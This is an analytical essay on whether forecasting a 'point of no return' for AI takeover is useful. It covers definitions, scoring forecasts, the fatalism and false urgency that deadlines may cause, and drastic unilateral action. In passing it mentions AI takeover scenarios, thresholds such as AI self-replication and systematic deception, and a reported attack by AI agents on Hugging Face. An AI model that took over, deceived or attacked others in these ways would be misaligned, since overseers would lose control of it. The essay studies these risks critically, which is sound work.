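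Ord was writing about terms such as AGI and superintelligence, but a reader's objection led him to discuss something closer to the point of no return. Ord plans around the arrival of transformative AI, such as AI that could take over if it were misaligned. The reader objected that people might disagree for years about whether it had arrived. Ord answered that he wants to forecast the deadline by which people need to have had their effect, for example by solving alignment or pausing AI development. He knew of no precise milestone that would serve the same purpose. If he forecast when AI could do 99 percent of remote jobs, he would need another forecast to connect that to the deadline, and he might get stuck on how hard the last 1 percent would be.

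This is a good answer to the complaint about gradual loss. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent chance that it comes between 3 and 100 years from now. With a forecast that broad, a boundary two years wide hardly matters. It matters much more to a campaign with a deadline this year or next, because the campaign is already at the boundary, where the concept of a point of no return is least useful.

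The story about the hikers doesn't answer the objection that the date depends on which plans are considered. The hikers may disagree about where the same cloud starts, but two people considering different sets of plans are forecasting different things. In the climate study, the date for staying below 2°C with 67 percent probability is 2035 under one policy and 2051 under another, and tolerating vagueness doesn't reconcile the two. To resolve this disagreement, people have to say which plan they mean.

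### Measuring irreversibility without a date

Another approach is to do without a date. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) measure irreversibility as the probability that a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI includes at least one of three permanent losses: human extinction, a collapse that permanently destroys the capacity for a viable civilization, or the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. If 20 out of 100 possible futures include such a catastrophe, and 4 of those 20 include a permanent loss, irreversibility is 20 percent. They count separately the futures in which people lose control gradually, without such a catastrophe.

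This probability can't replace the point of no return, because it describes how badly a catastrophe would turn out, not how much anyone could still do to prevent one. It can also rise when the world becomes safer. Suppose a new safeguard prevents 10 of the 20 catastrophes, including one that would have been permanent. The overall risk of permanent loss from catastrophes falls from 4 percent to 3 percent, but irreversibility rises from 20 percent to 30 percent, because 3 of the remaining 10 catastrophes are permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and recommend comparing the overall risks.

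They also warn against treating a failure to recover by some arbitrary date as proof that recovery is impossible. Someone who has observed only that failure should report only that. Kokotajlo's concept does not depend on such proof, because it concerns only one group's influence. But the formal definition needs a description of a good outcome, which a group could define as one that avoids all three permanent losses.

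### What a forecaster would still need

The critic was right that the original wording leaves the date undefined, but the formal definition can fix this. To use it, a forecaster still needs a set of plans, a value of q and a way to estimate the probabilities, and people who work on AI risk don't agree on any of these.

People disagree about which plans to include because they disagree about which ones are realistic. Colbourn, for example, has given up on solving alignment in time and wants a treaty, so he would see no point in including a plan that relies on research alone. Someone who thinks a treaty is impossible would leave out the plan Colbourn cares about most.

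Climate researchers had precedents for their choice of target and probability. Governments had already discussed limits of 1.5°C and 2°C in the Paris negotiations, and 67 percent is close to what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change means by "likely". Even so, Aengenheyster and colleagues called for more scientific and political debate about both choices. AI has no comparable convention. A q of 90 percent might put the point of no return in the past under every plan, while a q of 5 percent might put it decades away.

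The probabilities are the hardest part. The climate researchers could test their simple model against detailed models of the atmosphere and oceans, then run it thousands of times. Nobody has an equally well-tested model that could estimate the chance of a good outcome if governments start licensing AI developers in 2028. Forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project estimate when AI will reach certain abilities, which would be only one of the inputs to such a model. The model might start from the gap that Sienicki and Sienicki describe between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but they acknowledge that neither has an agreed unit of measurement, and that a widening gap would not by itself show that control had become inadequate.

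Reminding people to act early requires none of this, but a movement can organize many people around one year only if they accept roughly the same plans, q and estimates. A forecaster who names a year could at least publish all three with it, so that readers can see where they disagree.

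## The objection that the date can be known only afterwards

A date can be well defined and still pass without anyone noticing. Suppose a group has listed its plans, chosen the lowest chance of success it would accept, and worked out that its point of no return is the end of 2028. On New Year's Day 2029, its members will see the same companies, governments and headlines as the day before. Only their best plan's chance of success if started that day will have changed, and nobody can observe that chance.

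### Keeping score

Forecasters learn by comparing their probabilities with what happened. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. But the accuracy of a forecast of the point of no return depends on what a group could have achieved if it had acted. If AI takes over in 2038, the point of no return came by 2038, but it might have come in 2027 or in 2037. A failed campaign in 2030 doesn't show that the group was already too late, because a campaign with a 30 percent chance of success will usually fail. A success would be more informative. If a campaign begun in 2030 clearly brought about a treaty that prevented a takeover, that would be strong evidence against an estimate that put the group's point of no return in 2028.

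Unlike rain, an AI takeover may also leave nobody to score the forecasts, which would make the surviving record misleading. Suppose the point of no return passes by 2026 in 20 of 100 possible futures, and AI has taken over in 10 of those 20 by the time anyone checks. People could then check only the other 90 futures. Even with perfect knowledge, they would find that the point had passed in 10 of the 90, or 11 percent. A forecaster who had said 20 percent would look too pessimistic, even though that forecast was correct.

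### A forecast that comes due about now

Kokotajlo made a forecast of this kind around the end of 2021, in the comments on *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He gave a probability of "something like 20%" to an AI-induced point of no return within five years, or by about the end of 2026.

In one route he had in mind, similar to the persuasion story in his original post, cheaper and more effective propaganda and censorship would make governments and technology companies worse at handling an unfamiliar problem. The skeptic he was debating thought persuasion tools would have to be far stronger, able to get more than half the population to do whatever their users wanted.

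To settle the forecast, one would want to know how readily governments and companies responded to a new danger in 2021, and how readily they do now. The skeptic guessed that a chart of this responsiveness since the dawn of civilization would swing wildly, and that no one could predict how a given technology would affect it. If responsiveness was once much higher, someone could claim that the point of no return had already passed. Kokotajlo agreed about the swings but thought people should at least try to predict the effect. He admitted that he had no good metrics for persuasion or for the point of no return, but said he was working on the problem.

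In 2026 there is little evidence about whether the point of no return has passed. One reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, commented on the response to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to this reader, most of the public either didn't hear about the attack or dismissed it as hype, while governments and AI company employees took the risk seriously. If so, the institutions Kokotajlo was worried about are still paying attention, which counts against the point having passed in the way he described. But this is one person's impression, and it concerns only one of several ways the point could pass.

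The skeptic had told Kokotajlo that five uneventful years ought to change his mind. Kokotajlo agreed that they would be "a 20%-sized blow" to his timelines, but said he might not expect a later date, because the same years could be even stronger evidence against dates 20 or more years away. He thought the world would most likely resemble the end of a short story he had written about the next five years. In that case he would be more confident that the point of no return would come between 2026 and 2036.

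Suppose, as an invented example, that he began with a 20 percent probability that the point of no return would come in the first five years, 40 percent that it would come in the next ten, and 40 percent that it would come later. Ruling out the first five years raises each of the other two probabilities to 50 percent. If the events he saw were twice as likely given a date in the ten-year period as given a later one, the probability of the ten-year period rises to 67 percent.

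The update is sound if he knows that the point of no return hasn't passed. But he wrote only that it didn't seem to have passed, and his original post had explained how it could pass while AI still looked harmless. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody would have noticed yet if it had passed, and a 95 percent chance that nobody would have raised a false alarm if it hadn't. Five years without an alarm should then lower the 20 percent probability to about 12 percent, not to zero. If an alarm was equally likely either way, the probability should stay at 20 percent.

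Even a definite answer would reveal little about his judgment. Someone who gives an event a 20 percent chance expects it not to happen, and if it doesn't, the outcome favors a rival forecaster who said 4 percent by only 1.2 to 1.

### Milestones that people can measure

An obvious remedy is to forecast something easier to observe. The commenter who asked for measurable milestones under Ord's 2026 essay on timelines objected that it would be hard to tell when AI could take over. Ord had also suggested the point at which AI has made half of people permanently unemployable, and the commenter objected that this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary unemployment. The commenter predicted that these milestones would become less useful as they approached, a weakness Ord had already admitted in the term AGI.

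Ord agreed that his milestones were vague and could arrive at different times. But even a measurable milestone would need a second forecast to connect it to the deadline. In his example of AI that can do 99 percent of remote jobs, people might keep the last 1 percent for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. That would delay the milestone without giving anyone more time to solve alignment.

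Nobody can score the second forecast, which is how long before the jobs milestone the point of no return will come. Suppose someone predicts that AI will reach the milestone in 2033 and that the point of no return will come three years earlier. If the milestone arrives in 2033, the forecaster was right about the jobs, but that doesn't show whether the point of no return came in 2030.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar gap between benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and human-level AI. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But people can also expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and a year of accurate benchmark predictions won't settle that disagreement.

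Ord is right that the easiest thing to measure isn't necessarily the best thing to forecast. Still, a forecaster who predicts the two separately can discover errors in one of them, though even that can take time. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects events to have clearly refuted the prediction by mid-2027, but warns that judging such claims from public evidence could take longer if companies don't release their most powerful systems quickly.

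### Rules that take effect too late

Anyone drafting a law needs to define what it prohibits by signs that people can see before the harm occurs. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who researches AI governance, explained why in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). She objected to proposals that define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. If only the final outcome defines what the law prohibits, she argued, regulators can't act until the damage is done, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce the law. A regulator could try to ban a system earlier because it was likely to cause extinction, but would need an agreed way to show that likelihood.

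Nuclear treaties, she pointed out, use specific thresholds instead: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a delivery system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. For AI, she suggested thresholds such as the ability to replicate without human help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically. Developers would be liable for crossing one, whatever they intended. She expected that if the rule were vague and backed only by fines, companies would get around most of the ban, as multinationals do with taxes.

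A commenter doubted that most proposals define AGI by outcome, since the ones they had heard of restrict computing power or chips. One of these proposals would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips. Hernandez had already called limits on computing power a blunt substitute, predicting that policymakers would choose them if safety researchers offered nothing better and that company lawyers would learn to get around them.

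Her argument also applies to a promise to stop before the point of no return. The people who made it might not discover that they had broken it until it was too late. A visible threshold solves that problem, but whoever chooses it has to make Ord's second forecast. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much influence a particular group will have left when AI can replicate by itself. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to allow for a bad guess.

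### How far the coding forecasts moved

Even a forecast that people can check may need a lot of correction. The table gives median dates for automated coding from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with him.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| With *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2028 or earlier | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |

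The 2025 entries aren't exactly comparable with the others. Lifland's is for a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's is an upper bound inferred from his 2028 median for AGI, since AI that matches people at nearly everything can also code. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

Some of the early delay came from mistakes. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The model extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and gave about 40 percent weight to a curve that grows faster than exponentially. titotal showed that two such curves could both fit the past data closely, even though by 2030 one reached infinite task length and the other reached a task length of only a few months. The modelers had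 also set the starting length at 15 minutes with no allowance for error, and the curve they had shown the public didn't match the one in their simulations.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged some outright errors but rejected most of the criticisms. It argued that modeling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and compared the work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare without predicting the war precisely. Yet correcting the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved the forecast from one version of the model, with Lifland's inputs, by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, without any new evidence about AI. When the model's output was December 2028, Lifland had distrusted it enough to give 2030 as his own forecast, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

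AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved the dates earlier, citing METR's revised measurements and results from newer models. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would have to complete with 80 percent reliability, from three years of a person's work to one.

By August the group preferred a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the method, the factor's excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a factor of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

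But estimates of the present factor differ. METR found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. Respondents to an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a starting factor of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and a factor of 4 gives September 2027.

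Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from task length, coding speed and company revenue all gave nearly the same date. The group admitted that it might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI at the level of top experts were no closer together, even though Kokotajlo's date was getting near. Lifland found this somewhat concerning.

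The group also decided in August to assume in its forecasts that AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows AI down and the Automated Coder arrives late, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

A forecaster who uses such dates to estimate the point of no return will inherit their errors. titotal could find some of those errors because METR had published data to compare with the model. Nobody has comparable data on how much influence a group has lost.

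### Planning with only a probability

A defender can reply that planners need a probability beforehand and don't need to recognize the date when it comes. A student choosing between a doctorate and a job has to decide now, and she can take into account a 20 percent chance of losing her influence within five years without ever learning whether the forecast was right. When titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, Lifland answered for himself and Kokotajlo that this is hard without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, another reply to titotal, praises his technical critique but calls him much more confident in his philosophical conclusions.

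The defense works for a single decision but less well for people who make many such forecasts, because they can't learn from their errors. A forecaster who keeps saying 20 percent when the right answer is 5 percent may never discover the mistake.

Kokotajlo learns from *AI 2027* by checking whether the world is roughly following its detailed course of events and adjusting the scenario's speed. In August he judged that events were moving at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the Automated Coder in mid 2027. To do the same for influence, he would need dated predictions about something like the number of members of Congress who talk about catastrophic AI risk, an indicator he has mentioned.

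Accountability is also a problem when someone asks other people to act on the date. If a campaign raises money for a last chance in 2026 and nothing visible happens, its leaders can say that the point of no return passed quietly or that their work postponed it. Such excuses are harder to make when the forecast includes a stated measure. *AI 2027* predicted how prominent AI would be in a particular public survey, and this became its forecasters' largest error. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. A commenter trusted the survey over that impression, because people who follow AI mostly hear from others who care about it. Kokotajlo agreed that anyone with no other information should trust the survey more.

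The defense is weakest when a planner needs to know when to change course. Suppose a researcher plans to leave alignment research for a treaty campaign once there is an even chance that it is too late for her research to help, and she forecasts that this will happen in 2029. If there would be no observable sign that she had lost her influence, she can set the date of the move today, and nothing she sees before 2029 will give her a reason to change it. If she wants the option to leave earlier because the research is going badly, she has to decide which results would persuade her, and she will then be planning by observed signs as well as by a date.

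## The objection that deadlines cause fatalism or false urgency

A researcher who expects to lose her influence in 2029 may decide that three years is too short to achieve anything and stop trying. Or she may work every weekend, drop any project that takes longer than three years, and tell everyone she knows that time is running out. Critics of deadlines call the first reaction fatalism and the second false urgency. These reactions are opposites, so the same evidence can't easily support both objections. But a deadline could still cause both, in different people or in one person at different times.

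### How a warning can make people give up

A warning works if people believe that they are in danger and that they can do something about it. People who believe only that they are in danger can calm themselves more easily by avoiding the subject than by working on it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on this effect, in which presenting climate change as a problem for individuals to solve left people feeling helpless.

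A point of no return is especially awkward to warn people about because, by definition, action does little good after it. The same warning that gives people a reason to hurry beforehand gives them a reason to stop once they think the point has passed. Nobody can observe the date, so some people will think it has passed while others are still campaigning, and anyone among them who takes "no return" literally will see nothing left to do.

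Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In a preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of an online chat from September 2021, he passed on a reminder from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, that if people think AI developers can't coordinate, they won't try to.

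Suppose two companies would each pause their research if they thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to pause too. If a respected expert puts that likelihood at 30 percent and both companies believe it, neither pauses, and the expert seems to have been right. If the expert had said 70 percent, both would have paused, and the expert would again have seemed right. A forecast of the point of no return can be self-fulfilling in the same way if it depends on whether companies or governments cooperate, so a gloomy forecast could make that point come sooner.

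Although Yudkowsky was pessimistic about coordination, he thought that at least some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was more worried about what would happen once other groups had the technology. But he considered the main difficulty technical, and thought that even if a handful of projects coordinated well, they would fail to align their systems in time. Pessimism can reduce the number of people working on a technical problem, but it can't make the problem itself harder. Self-fulfilling pessimism is therefore a bigger concern for a treaty campaign than for alignment research.

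Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also called doom a self-fulfilling prophecy in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". On his podcast, Shapira discussed the remark with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI.

### Death with dignity

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The title was an April Fools' joke, but most of the post was serious. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

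Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds earns one point of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent earns about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 percent. He hoped this measure would help people stay motivated when their best work could only move the chance, in round numbers, "from 0% to 0%". He said that dying with dignity did not mean accepting death or giving up the fight.

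Some readers still found the slogan depressing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, agreed with the strategy but objected to the name, since people normally use the phrase for terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. It proposed a card-game expression instead. A player who is losing badly "plays to their outs" by looking for the few draws that could still win and preparing for one of them.

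In the comments, the reply's author mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. The author was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. One reader of Yudkowsky's original post said it had brought them to tears. Another defended it by comparing people who work on AI risk to soldiers who face awful odds and resolve to fight to the last breath.

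These are anecdotes, one of them second-hand, and they are about a very low chance of survival rather than a date. They show that pessimism can discourage some people already working on the problem, but not how many, or whether any did less work as a result.

### What low odds leave to do

The logical reply to fatalism is that the reason to act depends on how much acting would raise the chance of a good outcome, not on how high that chance already is. Raising it from 1 percent to 3 percent is worth as much as raising it from 60 percent to 62 percent.

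This is correct, but giving up can still be reasonable. If a group's best plan could once raise the chance of success by four percentage points and can now raise it by only a tenth of a point, its members have a good reason to consider other work, such as preventing pandemics. Fatalism is a mistake when people see bad odds and assume, without checking, that they have no influence.

Yudkowsky measures progress in points of dignity, which can hide large differences in how much the chance of survival changes. One point raises a 50 percent chance to about 67 percent, but raises a 0.1 percent chance to only about 0.2 percent. Yudkowsky was aware of this. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance seemed to be around 50 percent, because effort could change it most then, and that he had burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

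A better reply to fatalism is that nobody knows whether the date has passed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it has. Another year of her work would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if the date has passed, and 2 points if it hasn't. If she stopped because it was probably too late, she would give up an expected gain of 0.86 points, of which 0.8 come from the possibility she considers less likely.

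Yudkowsky warned against justifying an unlikely scheme by saying that everyone is doomed if it fails. Someone who reasons this way tends to do it again at each new difficulty. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each 30 percent likely to be true, has less than a 3 percent chance of working. In his view, a person could make at most one such assumption.

Fear can also lead people to reject a forecast rather than give up. A reader of Colbourn's 2026 post doubted that AGI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving that year, or more than a 10 percent chance of causing doom if it did. When asked what they would do if they believed both, the reader was unsure but said they might "go fairly crazy". Colbourn suspected the reader was avoiding a frightening conclusion, but the reader denied this and cited base rates and the current state of AI. Colbourn said few people went crazy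 over the nuclear threat during the Cold War, and that doing something about the danger had helped him. His advice to act would also help with fatalism, as long as there is something useful to do.

### The title of *AI 2027*

A deadline creates false urgency when it makes the danger seem nearer or more certain than the forecast behind it does, but urgency isn't a mistake if the danger is close. Commenters on Ord's 2026 essay on timelines argued about whether the title *AI 2027* creates false urgency.

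A reader asked why the scenario's title named 2027 when, at publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The reader would have chosen 2029 or 2030, and thought it was a little disingenuous to use the single most likely year. A co-author replied that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. The group had given Kokotajlo the final say because that seemed better than design by committee. The reader had understood that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the writing began.

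The co-author also thought it was fine to use the most likely year, as long as it wasn't too far out in the forecast's tails and the writers were open about it. The most likely year can come well before the median. In Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord described it in 2026, the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that such AI was more than 25 years away.

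Another commenter compared the scenario to planning a project. Someone might expect a project to take six months, but write a step-by-step plan that adds up to four, because nobody can say in advance which steps will run late. The dates in a detailed story about AI will be too early for the same reason.

The reader was more worried that the public would see a missed date and dismiss the people who had named it. One reply was that experts should warn people about a serious risk that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. The co-author later conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the two medians. They said that making the title catchy had not been an explicit aim, but that the value of telling people that things could get crazy very soon may have played a part.

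The explanation is believable, and the group published its medians. But many more people will remember the title, which the writers chose, than the medians.

### A countdown to October 9, 2027

The DitchAI countdown is an example of how other people can use a scenario's dates. It assumes that the length of hacking tasks AI can do will grow exponentially from 400 hours in August 2027 to 200,000 hours in December, and that the threshold for loss of control is 3,000 hours.

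At that rate, the length of the hacking tasks doubles about every two weeks, so a threshold of 6,000 hours would move the date by only two weeks. The date is less reliable than that small shift suggests, because the steep growth might start much earlier or later. The campaign says the date could fall anywhere from February 2027 to late 2030.

The site still counts down to a single day, labeled as its median estimate. The figures come from a scenario set earlier than the two forecasters' medians, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo thought events were running behind the scenario. Visitors also read that after the point of no return "there's no going back", although by the site's own definition of loss of control, people could still shut the data centers down.

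The campaign asks visitors to sign open letters and join PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Having something to do should reduce fatalism during the countdown, but the site offers no plan for October 10.

Climate campaigners have used countdowns too. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes clocks that show how long the world has until it uses up its carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide it can emit without passing a temperature limit. Cutting emissions slows these clocks, and reaching net zero in time would stop them. The AI countdown, however, continues at the same speed whatever its supporters achieve, unless the campaign resets it.

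Public alarm can also have effects that campaigners don't want. In the 2021 chat, someone asked Yudkowsky whether widespread fear could make AI research harder for everyone. He thought it might delay research by only a few months, and that officials might respond by insisting that their own government build AGI first. Another participant pointed out that public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that people had opposed good and bad uses alike and had driven the research to other countries.

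### When the date passes

Even if a forecast is right to give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in a given year, the year will pass without AGI nine times out of ten. If a campaign sets a new deadline every year and the chance stays at 10 percent, there is a 59 percent chance that the first five deadlines will all pass without AGI.

If 2026 ends without AGI, that should do little to discredit the campaign. Colbourn put the chance of AGI that year at 10 percent, and one commenter on Colbourn's post put it at virtually zero. An observer who gave the two forecasts equal credence at the start of the year should still give Colbourn's about 47 percent credence after a year without AGI.

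Ord wrote that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. If the year passes quietly, they may dismiss everyone associated with the date. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. He also warned that people who work on AI risk may have lost much of their power by the 2030s if AI comes late and their ideas seem discredited.

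Even a small harm might outweigh the benefit of a deadline. Suppose a campaign built around this year would add two percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if AGI comes this year, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of AGI this year is 10 percent, the expected benefit is 0.2 points. If AGI doesn't come, the campaign damages the credibility of everyone who works on AI risk. The campaign does more harm than good on average if that damage lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.22 points.

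A range of dates would avoid some of this, but people may not remember it or act on it. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he described similar abilities as possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Journalists can easily quote the first half of such a forecast without the second. When a reader complained that friends found a range of years hopelessly vague, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI's transformative effects before 2030 and think these effects will probably come before 2040.

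Some climate deadlines have already expired. In a 2017 essay in *Nature*, seven prominent figures in climate policy gave the world three years to start reducing its emissions, after which the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), published the week the three years ran out, asked what should happen next. The essay's warning agrees with the dates Aengenheyster and colleagues calculated for meeting the 1.5°C goal with their moderate policy. But for a two-in-three chance of meeting the 2°C goal, governments would have had until 2035 to start the same policy.

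The best-known climate deadline, 12 years to avoid catastrophe, came from a forecast range. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at its current rate. Headline writers used the early end of the range, as Colbourn did, and replaced the temperature limit with a catastrophe. If "likely" means a two-thirds chance, and the remaining third is split equally between earlier and later dates, warming had about a one-in-six chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030.

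Asayama and colleagues warned that people might become cynical and lose trust in climate science if the disaster they had been led to expect did not happen. They thought the message would appeal mainly to people already worried and could alienate others. Politicians might also look for ways to extend the deadline, for instance by letting temperatures pass the limit temporarily and counting it as a success if they fell later. A campaign for an AI treaty could have similar trouble if governments met its deadline by signing a weak treaty.

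Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, was unconvinced, pointing out that climate politics already revolves around a temperature target and asking why anyone should go against that. An expired deadline also doesn't have to ruin a movement. Headlines about a 12-year deadline set off school strikes and other protests, as Asayama and colleagues acknowledged, even though some earlier deadlines had already passed or soon would. Those protests are hard to reconcile with widespread fatalism, although people who had given up would not have attended them.

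### What the experiments found

Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 ways of persuading people to act on climate change among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. In that task, participants could work through up to eight pages of numbers, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page completed.

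Participants who received a message designed to cause negative emotions were 12.1 percent more willing to share information than the control group, the largest effect on sharing. But the same message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. Participants who received it also seemed to plant fewer trees.

The approaches that reduced tree planting also took participants the longest, which may have left less time for the task, so the reduction may not be a sign of fatalism. When the researchers adjusted for time, some approaches still reduced planting, and five others increased it.

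Another approach, perhaps the nearest equivalent to a deadline, made climate change feel closer in place and time. It raised belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and increased support for policies, but participants planted fewer trees. Showing people that collective action can work raised policy support among those who already believed at least moderately in climate change. This is consistent with warnings working better when people can see a useful response.

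The results apply only loosely to AI. The experiment did not compare the same message with and without a deadline. Its participants already believed strongly in climate change, averaging 85.7 out of 100, and knew roughly what reduces emissions. Fewer people may be convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, and people have less idea what to do about it. More of them may therefore resemble the climate doubters, whose policy support fell after the frightening message. But the researchers estimated the doubters' initial belief with a statistical model rather than measuring it beforehand. Completing a few pages of numbers, as participants did, is also very different from choosing a career or sustaining a campaign for years.

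Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied warnings about AI directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. That would be a kind of false urgency, since people would be worrying about the wrong danger.

The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with the control group. A dash means the article gives no result for that experiment.

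| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After adjustment for the number of tests, only the two results for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

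This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least in the short term. Institutions might still be distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites the experiments but describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. The experiments also don't settle the question of fatalism, because people can become more worried and still do nothing. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their article analyzes only the ratings of risks and benefits.

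On this evidence, the objection that deadlines cause false urgency is stronger than the objection that they cause fatalism. The climate headlines and the DitchAI countdown turned a wide range of dates into a single deadline, and the title *AI 2027* had a similar effect on readers who never saw the forecasts. The claim that deadlines cause fatalism rests mostly on a plausible mechanism, a few personal accounts and a tree-planting result with another likely explanation. None of these studies measured how much trust a movement loses when its date passes, so Ord's warning remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by asking the same people about AI risk before and after October 9, 2027.

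## The objection that a closing window excuses drastic unilateral action

Someone who believes in a deadline may do something worse than give up or exaggerate. If time is short and laws, treaties and persuasion all seem too slow, one person, company or state might decide to act unilaterally, doing something that affects everyone without the others' agreement.

### What a forecast leaves unproved

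The critics fear the argument that one actor would be justified in taking drastic action alone because the window for preventing an AI takeover is about to close and ordinary means can't work in time.

A forecast point of no return is evidence that the window is closing and, together with an estimate of how long a law or treaty takes, that ordinary means are too slow. But drastic unilateral action is justified only if it would also work, would do less harm than waiting, and is something the actor is entitled to do. The forecast date is relevant to these conditions only through how much harm waiting would do.

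Suppose a laboratory is considering forcing its rivals to stop. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary politics is already too late, in which case politics has a 1 percent chance of producing a good outcome. Otherwise that chance is 30 percent, so waiting gives a 9.7 percent chance overall. Forcing rivals to stop has a 3 percent chance of success, and failure would discredit everyone who had warned about AI, halving the chance of a good outcome through politics. Acting therefore gives only a 7.7 percent chance overall.

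If the laboratory were certain that it was too late for politics to work, waiting would give a 1 percent chance of success and acting about 3.5 percent. The comparison reverses only because the laboratory is certain about the date, since the act is no more likely to work than before. But nobody can be certain of that date, because the point of no return can't be observed. Even with that certainty, the calculation would leave out whether a laboratory may do this to people who had no say.

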